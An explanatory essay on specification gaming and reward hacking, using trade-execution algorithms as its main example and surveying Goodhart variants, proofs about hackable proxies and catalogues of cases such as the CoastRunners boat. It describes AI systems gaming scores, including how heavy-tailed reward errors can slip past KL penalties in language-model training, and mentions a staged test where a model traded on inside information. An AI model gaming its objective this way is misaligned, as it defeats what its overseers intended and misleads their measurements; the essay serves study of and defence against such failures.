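# Specification gaming and the harm done by narrow optimisers, with trading systems as the main example

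## Specification gaming, proxies and narrow optimisers

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal objective of a task without achieving what the people who set the task wanted. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues defined the term this way in *Specification gaming* (2020), an article for the AI laboratory DeepMind, and applied it to people as well as machines. For example, a student who copies a classmate's homework gets the right answers and the reward for them without learning the material.

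The definition depends on a gap between the objective, which is the measure or instruction a system receives, and the intended goal, which is what somebody hoped to get by setting that objective. Often the goal is too hard to put into numbers, or success comes too rarely to guide learning, so people use a measurable stand-in called a proxy. For example, homework marks are a proxy for learning, and points in a game are a proxy for playing it well. Proxies work in many cases, but a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people make it the target, an observation known as Goodhart's law.

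### CoastRunners

The standard example comes from reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment and receives a number, called the reward, that depends on what happens there. Training repeatedly shifts the agent towards actions that brought more reward over the long run. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, illustrate the method with a household robot that has to put away a mug. The robot gets positive reward for bringing the mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. The designers supply the reward but don't show the robot the right movements, so it learns whatever behaviour training finds that earns reward.

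In the computer game CoastRunners, most players take the aim to be finishing a boat race quickly and ahead of the other boats. But players score points by hitting targets along the route, not by making progress around the course. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), researchers at the company assumed that the score would reflect the race, and they put the game into an internal benchmark for learning systems. The agent they trained found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored about 20 percent higher on average than human players.

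OpenAI does not say who those players were or how many games they played, so the 20 percent figure is rough. It is more certain that circling the lagoon scored higher than completing the course normally, so the agent had done its job as the score defined it. Krakovna and colleagues attribute such cases to how the task was specified, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm.

Accounts differ on where the faulty specification came from. Krakovna and colleagues describe the points for targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward that designers add to make a task easier to learn. OpenAI's own account mentions no such addition, and describes the points as the game's ordinary score, which the researchers used as it was. A bad objective can therefore arise without carelessness, when someone takes a respectable measure and uses it for a purpose it does not fit. Dharna and colleagues point out that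 with a different layout of targets, or without the lagoon, the same score would probably not have taught the agent to go in circles, so reading the scoring rule alone would not have revealed the fault.

Researchers usually call specification gaming "reward hacking" when the objective is a numerical reward. Some, such as Dharna and colleagues, use the two terms interchangeably, but specification gaming is broader, since an objective can also be a verbal instruction or a fixed target. Neither term has a precise boundary. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a list of cases that went online in 2018, describes its category as somewhat vague and includes only behaviour that is clearly a hack rather than just a poor solution. In *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw (2025) writes that people more or less know reward hacking when they see it. He proposes a stricter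 test, in which pursuing a proxy within one distribution of behaviours makes the system do worse at the true objective outside that distribution.

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two surprising solutions. In one, designers wanted a robot arm to place a red block on top of a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, but the arm flipped the red block over instead. In the other, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that startled human experts and proved pivotal in the game. They place both solutions on one spectrum and say they have no objective way to divide it. Any judgment that a system gamed its specification therefore depends on a claim about what somebody wanted, and people can dispute that claim.

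### Four failures that look similar

A side effect occurs when a system pursuing its objective harms something the objective does not mention. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a hypothetical robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. The robot moves the box, but it knocks over and breaks a vase of water in its path. In another of the paper's examples, a cleaning robot rewarded for an environment free of messes disables its own vision so that it finds none. This is reward hacking, because the robot gets its reward while the office stays dirty. Amodei and colleagues trace both failures to a wrong objective, one that would lead to harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data. Adding a penalty for breaking the vase helps protect that vase, but a room holds many things a robot can damage, and the designer may not be able to list them all.

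In a malfunction, the system fails at its literal objective as well as the intended one. On 1 August 2012, the US brokerage firm Knight Capital had 212 customer orders to fill. The firm had wrongly installed new code in its order router, the program that passes orders to the market. The error triggered a defective function, which left the router unable to recognise when it had filled an order. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2013) found that the router sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes, which did not follow the customers' instructions even literally. Knight traded over 397 million shares and eventually lost more than $460 million.

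Misuse requires a person with a harmful aim. For example, a trader is spoofing if he writes software to place orders that he intends to cancel before they trade, in order to mislead others about supply and demand. The program's objective matches his goal, but the goal is harmful. A learning program could in principle produce the same pattern of orders without anyone having told it to mislead, and that would not be misuse. The AI Incident Database makes a similar distinction. It classifies the CoastRunners case as an unintentional failure under system safety, a separate domain from "malicious actors & misuse".

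The last confusion is with goal misgeneralisation, in which a system receives a correct objective in training but still learns to pursue something else. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a game in which the player dodges obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin gave a reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end as skilfully as before. The agent behaved as though it were maximising a different reward, one that had coincided with the training reward in every training level. That different reward is also a proxy, but the agent acquired it in training and no designer chose it.

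The two cases can be told apart by their scores, since the boat's was excellent while the coin agent's collapsed once the coin moved. They also needed different remedies. CoastRunners needed another scoring rule, whereas in CoinRun Langosco and colleagues kept the rule and varied the levels. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the results.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add the condition that the system must still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, which distinguishes this failure from plain breakdown. In one example, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and trained alongside an expert that did so. When paired at test time with a partner that took a wrong order, it followed the partner and avoided obstacles well, even as its reward fell further below zero. When the researchers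 turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. They count only the first case as goal misgeneralisation. Under their definition, the system's behaviour must fit some goal other than the intended one, but the system need not represent a goal internally or want to pursue it.

These categories overlap in practice. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a badly specified goal can also generalise badly. Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the specification, so under their definition, training in an environment where the coin never moves is itself a specification error. Treating the objective and the training data separately is clearer, because designers correct them in different ways.

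### What makes an optimiser narrow

A narrow optimiser pursues one measure in one domain and has no representation of effects outside that domain. Amodei and colleagues explain that a one-sided objective is dangerous in a large environment because it implicitly expresses indifference to every aspect of the world it doesn't cover. Let *x* stand for whatever the objective measures and *y* for everything else. A system that chooses the action with the highest value of *U(x)* will choose action A over action B if A scores even slightly higher, whatever the two actions do to *y*. The system can therefore accept any loss in *y* for a tiny gain in *x*, without being hostile to *y*.

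A narrow optimiser has no term for *y* in its objective and no information about *y*. Adding the term will not help if the program takes in no data from which to calculate it. A model trained on a vast range of text may have plenty of information about the consequences of an action even though its objective leaves them out. Such a model is not a narrow optimiser, but it can still game a specification.

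Narrow optimisers become harmful when their actions have effects outside their domain. In trading, for example, a large sale can change the price that everyone else faces. AlphaGo optimised one measure in one domain, but its narrowness did no damage because nothing beyond the board depended on where it placed its stones.

### Searching for a high score and following a rule

Reinforcement learning and evolutionary algorithms both search for solutions that meet the designer's stated criteria, including solutions the designer never thought of. Evolutionary algorithms do this by generating many candidates, scoring them, keeping and varying the best, and repeating the process. Optimisation pressure is how hard a system searches, whether through more options tried, more training or greater ability. Krakovna and colleagues argue that even a slight error in a specification can matter more as algorithms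 improve. A very good algorithm may find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a poorer algorithm misses it and ends up closer to the designer's intent.

Many automated systems do not compare alternatives or seek a score. For example, a program might sell 500 shares every minute until it has none left. If buyers disappear, it keeps selling at ever worse prices because its instructions contain no condition about price. That gap was there from the start, but the owner discovers it only when circumstances change. Unlike the boat agent, which found the lagoon by seeking a higher score, the selling program would not find a loophole however long it ran.

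Whether the selling program games its specification depends on the definition. It does under Krakovna and colleagues' definition, because it satisfies a literal objective and misses the intended goal. It does not qualify for the 2018 list, which requires a clear hack. The label matters less than what such a case can show. An accident with a fixed rule can show that an objective left out something important, but not what a stronger search would do with the same omission, because the rule did not search. Selling 5,000 shares a minute instead of 500 would probably do more harm, but it would increase only the scale of the selling, not the optimisation pressure.

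A simple trading rule can also be the product of a search, even if it is fixed by the day it trades. For example, a firm may test a thousand settings and keep the one with the lowest measured cost. Any weakness in the cost measure may then have shaped the rule.

### How an order reaches the market

The client is the investor who wants to buy or sell, such as a pension fund. A broker routes the client's order to an exchange or another trading venue, as SEC staff explain in a report on the trading of January 2021. Many venues keep an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell at stated prices. Suppose the book holds three offers to buy 1,000 shares each, at $50.00, $49.90 and $49.50. A client who sells 3,000 shares at once uses up all three offers and gets an average of $49.80 a share, with the last share selling for 50 cents less than the first. This book has little liquidity, which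 is the amount a trader can buy or sell without moving the price much.

A large order costs even more if other traders learn of it in advance. Third Way's *The Need For Speed* gives the example of a mutual fund with 100,000 Coca-Cola shares to sell. Traders who know of the sale lower the prices they offer, so the fund tries to hide it by selling in small pieces.

An execution algorithm automates this work. It splits a client's large order into small ones and sends them to the market according to a rule. *FX execution algorithms and market functioning* (2020), a study by a committee at the Bank for International Settlements, describes a "parent order" of $100 million split into 100 "child orders" of $1 million each. The study estimated that such algorithms handled 10 to 20 percent of global spot currency trading, or some $200–400 billion a day. The simplest send equal slices at regular intervals,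 and more elaborate ones respond to changing market conditions. All of them carry out an order that someone else has decided on, unlike algorithms that trade to make a profit.

Selling fast pushes the price down, selling slowly leaves the client exposed to price changes in the meantime, and waiting for good prices may leave part of the order unsold. BIS calls this trade-off the "execution trilemma". No setting is best on all three counts, so any goal the client gives the algorithm is already a simplification of what he wants.

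One common simplification is the participation rate, the share of current market volume that the algorithm must account for. At 10 percent, the algorithm trades about 5,000 of the client's shares in a minute when 50,000 change hands. If volume triples, so does the target. Volume serves as a proxy for liquidity because one more seller should go unnoticed when many shares are trading. The proxy fails when volume is high for some other reason, such as panic. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, an algorithm was selling futures at 9 percent of volume "without regard to price or time", in the words of the official report quoted by Mother Jones (2010).

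### Who can be harmed

An algorithm can follow a client's instruction exactly and still hurt the client, other traders or the public. The client suffers if the program keeps to its participation rate but sells far below the price it would have got by selling more slowly. Such a loss is a gap between the objective the program was given and the result the client wanted. BIS notes that users of execution algorithms carry the market risk until the trade is complete, whereas a client who asks a dealer for a price on the whole amount passes that risk to the dealer at once.

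Harm to other traders and to the public is a side effect, since the client's order contains nothing about them. Other traders may have to sell at a price the algorithm has just pushed down. The public includes people who never trade in that market but depend on it to work, such as savers whose pensions are invested there. BIS judged that execution algorithms help markets function in normal conditions, but warned that self-reinforcing feedback loops could set off a sharp price move. The US SEC's market access rule covers a similar range of victims. The law firm Seward & Kissel, writing about the Knight case, quotes the rule's purpose as making brokers control their risks to protect other market participants, the integrity of trading and the stability of the financial system. The rule also covers the broker's own finances, and Knight's loss fell on Knight itself.

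Not every market loss belongs on this list, because the same fall in price can hurt one trader and enrich another. A client who sells too cheaply gives the buyer a bargain. Amodei and colleagues argue more generally that people want to avoid side effects that harm others' interests, not ones that everyone likes. To count the damage from an algorithm, an investigator has to establish who was on each side of its trades and who had to trade afterwards at the prices it caused.

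## What theory says about optimising a proxy

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The more familiar version, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, comes from a 1997 article by Strathern on audits in British universities. Neither version explains why the regularity collapses or how much damage follows. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

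Regressional Goodhart arises because anyone who selects for a high score also selects for the errors that raised it. For example, a fund that keeps the trading strategy with the best record out of a thousand has selected partly for luck.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a system into a range where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Sometimes the relationship was only a simplification that worked in ordinary cases. A cost formula fitted to sales of 1,000 shares, for example, may go badly wrong for a sale of a million. In other cases the relationship itself changes, as when trading volume stops being a good sign of liquidity in a panic. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this failure harder to anticipate than the regressional kind, because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up.

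In causal Goodhart, acting on the proxy breaks its link to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a regulator who uses a wind-speed model to place windmills. If he builds enough of them in one area, they alter the wind and the model no longer applies. Likewise, a fund's strategy may look profitable at past prices but lose money once the fund's own purchases push prices up.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with aims of its own. A spoofer who places buy orders he plans to cancel can fool an algorithm that treats the order book as a sign of demand. More data would reduce a regressional error but do little against a spoofer, who can adapt to whatever the algorithm measures.

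### Choosing the best of a thousand

In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of the regressional case, the proxy equals the goal plus normally distributed noise. Suppose a firm tests 1,000 settings for an execution algorithm. The settings' true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each test adds an independent error with the same distribution.

The largest of 1,000 draws from such a distribution averages about 3.24. Test scores spread more widely than true values, with a standard deviation of √2, so the best score averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. Value and error contribute equally to the spread, so on average half of any high score is error. The winning setting therefore has a true value of about 2.3. The same calculation for smaller and larger searches gives these averages:

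| Settings tested | Best test score | True value of the winner | Highest true value available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The gap between score and value widens with every row, but the value also keeps rising. The firm's winning setting will do worse than its score, but the firm still does better by searching than by choosing at random. A noisier test makes the search less useful. If the variance of the error is nine times that of the true values, only a tenth of a high score reflects true value.

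*Embedded Agency* describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest form to deal with, since a statistician can use Bayes' rule to discount the score. In this example, the firm would halve every score. That corrects the forecast but doesn't change which setting the firm chooses, because the ranking stays the same. The discount changes the choice only when some scores are noisier than others. A setting that did well in one day of tests should be discounted more than one that did almost as well over a year.

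### When a few errors are enormous

The firm kept half its gain because very large errors are extremely rare in a normal distribution. They are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution, where the probability of exceeding a given size falls more slowly than any exponential curve. When two independent heavy-tailed quantities have a large sum, it is usually because one of them is extremely large.

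Suppose one test in a hundred contains a data fault that adds a false gain of between 0 and 1,000 points. Among 1,000 tests, about ten will have the fault. The setting with the largest false gain will almost always win, because a point or two of true value cannot make up the difference. On average, the winning setting will have a true value of about 0, no better than one picked at random. These faults have a maximum size, so they only approximate a heavy tail, but the mechanism is the same.

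*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this result, describing how the average true value of the options whose proxy score passes some bar changes as the bar rises. If the proxy's error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average falls back to the average across all options. If the error is independent and has a light enough tail, and true value has no upper limit, the average rises without limit. Whether searching harder raises average true value therefore depends more on the rare, extreme errors than on the typical ones.

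Their main concern is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models. Developers first fit a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer, and then train the language model to score well on it. To limit exploitation of the reward model's errors, they subtract a penalty from the score when the language model departs from its original behaviour. The penalty is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much training has changed the probabilities of the model's outputs.

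Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward has a heavy tail, some behaviour achieves an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL penalty, by making enormous rewards slightly more common. For example, suppose rewards follow a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed and has an average of 0. Raising the probability of rewards above 10,000 to one in a thousand lifts the average to about 15, with a KL penalty of about 0.02. Raising the probability of rewards above a million to one in 100,000 lifts the average just as much, with a penalty of only about 0.0003. If all that extra reward is error, the true value barely changes. The proof shows only that such behaviour exists, and training may not find it.

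Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores mostly consistent with light tails. They could not search all possible texts, so they do not rule out rare texts with huge scores. A developer can also remove the heavy tail by capping the reward, but the cap can itself be a misspecification. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. Financial returns really are heavy-tailed, so an agent with capped rewards has no incentive to account for huge gains or losses.

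In this model an independent error can cancel the gain from selection, but it cannot make selection worse than choosing at random. An option with a higher true value needs less luck to pass any given threshold, so the options that pass are on average at least as good as the full set. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds a negative correlation between proxy and goal among the top scores when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls optimisation in this "strong" regime actively harmful, but it is harmful only compared with stopping earlier, since true value is falling from a peak back towards the average.

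Selecting for high proxy scores can push average true value below that of all the options only if the proxy's error depends on true value. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence seems to fail in practice, and that the obvious ways of weakening this assumption make their reassuring theorem false. In their counterexample, true value follows a normal distribution. The proxy is exact when true value lies outside the range from −1 to 1, and inside that range it has a normal error averaging zero. Very high scores then come almost entirely from large errors on middling options. Kwa and colleagues say that average true value approaches 0 as the required score rises, although direct calculation gives 1. Either way, it does not keep rising with the required score, even though the error is unbiased and light-tailed.

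### Leaving something out

An objective that is measured without error can also do damage if it omits something valuable that uses the same resources. Suppose a broker has $10 million to divide between the speed of its execution algorithm and the quality of the prices it gets. If it spends *x* million on speed and *y* million on price quality, the client's benefit is √*x* + √*y*, so each extra million spent on either one helps less than the one before. The broker starts by spending $2 million on each and leaves $6 million unspent. The client then rewards the broker for *x* alone, and the broker spends the spare $6 million on speed before it cuts anything from price quality.

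| Stage | *x* | *y* | √*x* + √*y* | ln *x* + ln *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 1.39 |
| Spare budget all spent on speed | 8 | 2 | 4.24 | 2.77 |
| Half the price budget moved to speed | 9 | 1 | 4.00 | 2.20 |
| Nearly all of it moved | 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.46 | −0.01 |
| All of it moved | 10 | 0 | 3.16 | falls without limit |

The proxy, *x*, rises at every stage. The client's benefit also rises while the broker has spare money, then falls as the broker moves money from prices to speed. A client who checked the scheme during the first stage would find that it worked. The best division, 5 on each, would have given the client a benefit of 4.47.

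With square roots, the client still ends up better off than when he started, because the loss from spending nothing on prices is limited. The last column uses logarithms instead, which makes *y* essential to the client. The loss then has no bound, even though the proxy gains very little in the final stages.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove general conditions under which optimising a proxy becomes harmful. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but a robot's objective includes only some of them. The person prefers more of every attribute, but resources are limited, so raising one indefinitely requires cutting another. The proof also requires that pushing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to do serious harm. Under these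 conditions, optimising any fixed objective that omits an attribute eventually drives the person's utility below any given level, whichever algorithm is used. Logarithmic utility meets the second condition, but square-root utility does not.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they put only the first two into the objective. In the calculation, overall utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. It ends below its starting level whichever two attributes the objective includes.

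Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also work out two remedies. One is to forbid any change to the omitted attributes. If the broker must keep *y* at 2, the client's benefit climbs to 4.24 and stays there, because every gain in the proxy now also benefits the client. The other is to revise the objective as conditions change. When *x* is 8 and *y* is 2, the next unit of spending adds about 0.32 to the client's benefit if spent on prices and about 0.17 if spent on speed, so the client should start rewarding prices. In the general model, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible outcome.

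Both remedies have strict requirements. The first needs a system that can tell what it is affecting, which a narrow optimiser cannot do. Revising the objective requires a person who can see the state of the world and a system that changes it slowly enough for that person to react. Whatever the system takes from one attribute must also go to another. Without this last condition, the system might destroy a great deal of *y* for a tiny gain in *x*, so the safest policy in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

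### Paying for one task among several

Economists had studied a similar problem in employment. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 paper *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* is about workers who divide their attention between several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. The paper's best-known example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. The bonus encourages effort but draws the teacher away from encouraging things the tests don't cover, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

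They advise weakening the incentive on what the employer can measure. The case for paying by results on one task gets weaker as the other tasks competing for the worker's attention become harder to measure. In one version of the model, where the unmeasured task is essential and the worker will do some work without a bonus, the best contract is a flat wage. They also suggest giving tasks that are easy to measure to one worker and tasks that are hard to measure to another.

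The broker's figures show why a weaker incentive can help. Suppose a worker has 10 hours to divide between two tasks, and the employer's benefit is again √*x* + √*y*. With a strong bonus on the first task, he spends all 10 hours on it, and the benefit is 3.16. On a flat wage, he produces the same benefit in 5 hours if he divides his time evenly. If he works more than 5 hours this way, the employer does better without the bonus, even if he works far fewer than 10.

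*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares AI designers to people who draft contracts. Both have to turn their goals into something they can implement, and both lose part of the goal in doing so. In a more recent result, described in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), Wang and Huang treat the problem as an equilibrium and prove that an agent optimising a finite set of scores must under-invest in the qualities those scores omit.

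The analogy does not hold for the flat wage. Holmström and Milgrom's worker does a reasonable job without a bonus, out of habit, pride or interest. A program trained from scratch has no such motives, and it learns nothing from a constant reward. To follow their advice, a designer needs to give the program an acceptable default behaviour, such as a strategy already in use, and limit how far the reward can move it from that default.

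### Whether a proxy can be safe to optimise

Some proxies might be harmless simplifications that never rank a worse outcome above a better one. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) investigate how often such proxies exist. They compare policies, which are complete rules for what to do in each situation. A proxy and a true reward are "hackable" if one policy can score higher than another on the proxy but earn less true reward. If no such pair exists, they are unhackable, and raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

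Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it gives equal scores to some outcomes the owner ranks differently but never reverses the owner's ranking.

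That result holds only if the robot either always cleans a room or never does. If it can also clean a room some of the time, the proxy becomes hackable. Cleaning the kitchen every day and the bedroom nine days in ten gives the owner an average of 1.9 points a day and scores 0.9 on the proxy. Cleaning only the attic gives the owner 1 point but scores 1 on the proxy, so the worse policy has the higher score.

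Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if raising its score can never lower the true reward. They prove that when the set of policies is rich enough, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give every policy the same score. The set is rich enough if it contains an open set, which roughly means that the system can adjust its behaviour slightly in every direction. The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. It makes no assumption about how the environment responds.

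The proof uses the fact that a policy's total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. Policies therefore behave like points on a map, where each reward has straight, evenly spaced contour lines. If the contours of the proxy and the true reward cross at any angle, a small step in some direction raises one reward and lowers the other. The contours must be parallel to avoid this, which means the two rewards either agree or are exact opposites. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal, or nearly free of randomness, does not help, because the system can still take a small step.

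A finite list of policies appears on the map as scattered points, so the contours can often turn a little without reversing the order of any two. Skalse and colleagues prove that a finite list always has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) slightly corrects this theorem by adding the condition that the policies must not all lie on one line in the map, because a linear reward can only rise, fall or stay constant along a line.

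The same 2026 paper extends the argument to systems with the right reward but a wrong model of the world. For example, a firm might train a trading program to maximise profit in a simulated market that understates how far large orders move prices. The program can learn a strategy that makes money in the simulator but loses it in the real market. The paper proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies. Even for a finite list of policies, there may be no imperfect model that avoids them, apart from trivial ones. The paper does offer a safe horizon, a limit on how far ahead the system plans, within which any reversal stays smaller than a chosen tolerance.

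These theorems prove that misranked pairs exist, which is much weaker than proving that an optimiser will end up with the worse behaviour in such a pair. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" for this reason. The definition also counts harmless reversals, in which a behaviour with a low proxy score would be very good. For example, an agent that learns to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, but the mere possibility would make its reward hackable.

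### Judging a proxy by ordinary behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines hacking in a way that fits how people choose proxies. A designer usually has some ordinary behaviour in mind, which the paper calls the base policy, and picks a measure that tracks the goal under that behaviour. A reward function counts as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that arise under the base policy. The proxy is hackable if optimising it produces less true reward than the base policy did.

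One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help regulate the flow among human drivers. The true goal is to minimise total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. Once training optimised for speed, that correlation broke down and commutes became longer than under the base policy.

The firm with 1,000 settings shows how the two definitions differ. Its test scores have a correlation of about 0.71 with true value, but they rank many pairs of settings in the wrong order, which makes them hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition. Under the correlation-based definition, no reward hacking has occurred, because the top-scoring setting is better than a typical one.

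The broker is a harder case because whether the outcome counts as hacking depends on the baseline. With square roots, the client's benefit rises from 2.83 to 3.16, so it is not hacking when compared with the starting point. But if the base policy is a broker that has already spent its spare budget, the baseline is 4.24 and the same outcome counts as hacking. A designer who compares a system with poor existing practice may therefore overlook a large loss.

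Laidlaw and colleagues use the definition to derive a method of prevention. They prove that the proxy reward, minus a suitable penalty for departing from the base policy, gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. The penalty can be smaller when the correlation is stronger. They measure the departure by comparing how often the system and the base policy reach each situation and take each action there, using the χ² (chi-squared) divergence instead of the KL divergence.

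The choice of penalty matters because of the heavy tails that Kwa and colleagues studied. The KL penalty for raising the probability of scores above 10,000 to one in a thousand was only 0.02. The χ² penalty for the same change is about 900,000, because χ² squares the factor by which each probability grew. If the error has a finite variance, limiting χ² also limits how far the average error can move. But the limit also keeps the system closer to behaviour that people have already seen, even when better behaviour lies further away.

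### Which assumptions fail in practice

Real systems often choose from a short list of policies. A client who can set a participation rate of only 5, 10 or 15 percent has three policies, so the impossibility theorem does not apply. Volume may still be an unsafe proxy, because the theorem for finite lists shows only that some unhackable proxy exists. But the client can check every pair of policies against past orders. A trading program with thousands of adjustable parameters can vary its behaviour continuously, so nobody can check every pair.

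Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the robot eventually pushes its objective as high as it will go, and Kwa and colleagues' result about heavy tails concerns a threshold that rises without limit. Actual searches stop earlier, and *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) examines that case. It proves that, under fairly general conditions, true reward has at most one turning point as optimisation of the proxy gets stronger. In the model in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a sufficiently capable agent with an imperfect objective causes catastrophe unless the objective carries an astronomical amount of information about what people want. But even an objective with little information can beat the status quo if the agent's abilities are limited enough.

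Neither result shows where the limit lies. To find the turning point, a designer has to observe the true reward at least occasionally, and designers usually need a proxy because the true reward is hard to observe. The limit also depends on the optimiser's ability, so a firm that switches to a stronger optimiser cannot assume that a proxy that worked before is still safe.

The assumption that error is independent of true value is probably the least realistic one, and it makes the theory too optimistic. If errors are independent and light-tailed, more optimisation should always help. Yet *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured a fall in true performance under heavy optimisation. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because errors depend on true value, so that pushing for a high score brings in features people dislike. They do not rule out that those reward models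 had heavy-tailed errors instead.

Anyone who has to use a proxy can still act on these results by keeping the system close to behaviour already observed and stopping the search before the score reaches its maximum. They can also judge the selected result by a measure that was not used to select it. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) does this for programs written by AI agents, using tests the agents never see, and finds that longer searches do not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden scores. If the second measure reveals a problem, they can correct the proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, optimising a reward repaired by its procedure yields a policy no worse than the reference policy.

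A narrow optimiser has no data on the things it might damage, so much of the protection has to come from limits on what it may do. The program that sells 500 shares a minute could stop selling below a minimum price. Laidlaw and colleagues caution that constraints only shift the difficulty to deciding what to constrain and how tightly. A minimum price protects the client from a very bad sale, but he will set it according to what he can afford to lose, and other traders may be in trouble well before the price falls that far.

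## Catalogues of cases and what they can show

The theorems show that most proxies leave room for behaviour that raises the score while making the intended result worse, but they don't show that real systems find such behaviour. Much of the evidence that they do began as stories researchers told each other at conferences about programs that had got round their scoring rules. The researchers repaired the rules and left the episodes out of their published papers. Three collections have since recorded many of these stories.

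### How the collections were made

For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked the field's mailing lists for stories about evolutionary algorithms. They received 90 submissions and picked 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection, which appeared in final form in 2020. The people who had run the experiments told the stories themselves and became co-authors. A story qualified if the result had surprised the researcher, so roughly half of the stories are not about failures. In one of these, a simulated organism had to follow a trail whose end it could not sense, and it evolved a step counter that stopped it in exactly the right place.

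Krakovna's public list, announced in *Specification gaming examples in AI*, has a narrower purpose and includes only clear hacks, not surprising successes. In 2018 she merged several older lists and added a form that anyone can use to submit a case. The list had about 60 entries by April 2020, according to Krakovna and colleagues. Krakovna decides whether a case fits the definition, but the announcement describes no procedure for checking the facts.

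In August 2026 Dharna and colleagues extended the approach to machine learning as a whole, with 26 cases from the work of over 100 researchers. They posted an open call and approached people they knew had a good story. Sixteen of the cases are newly documented and told by the researchers involved. The rest come from papers, blog posts and interviews, supplemented in some cases by details from the researchers. An appendix gives the origin of each case. Dharna and colleagues mostly leave out staged tests, such as one in which a language model traded on inside information in a simulated firm, because they want behaviour that emerged while researchers were working on something else. Like the 2018 collection, theirs includes successes, such as AlphaGo's famous move.

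In both papers, checking a story means asking the people who were there, not repeating the experiment. This guards against exaggeration in the retelling, but the explanation of what happened still depends on the teller's memory and judgement. The collections also overlap. Krakovna's list drew on earlier collections, and she, Lehman and Clune all co-wrote the 2026 paper. The CoastRunners boat appears in both her list and that paper, so adding up the entries would count some cases twice.

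### A flawed score

The cases differ in where the objective departed from the designer's goal, and this determines what the designer has to fix. In the simplest group, the score itself was wrong.

NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987. To win, the player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carry it back to the surface. A program can easily detect a win, but agents win so rarely that rewarding only wins gives them nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore commonly train agents on the game's own score, which also goes up when the player kills monsters, collects gold or descends a level. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels and kept killing monsters instead of making progress.

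This case is less clear-cut than the boat that circled a lagoon. An agent too weak to survive further down would also stay near the top, and its camping would be a poor solution, not a hack. To tell the two apart, researchers would need an agent that could descend safely but stayed near the top. Either way, agents that were getting no closer to the amulet scored highly, so anyone who looked only at the results table would have overestimated them.

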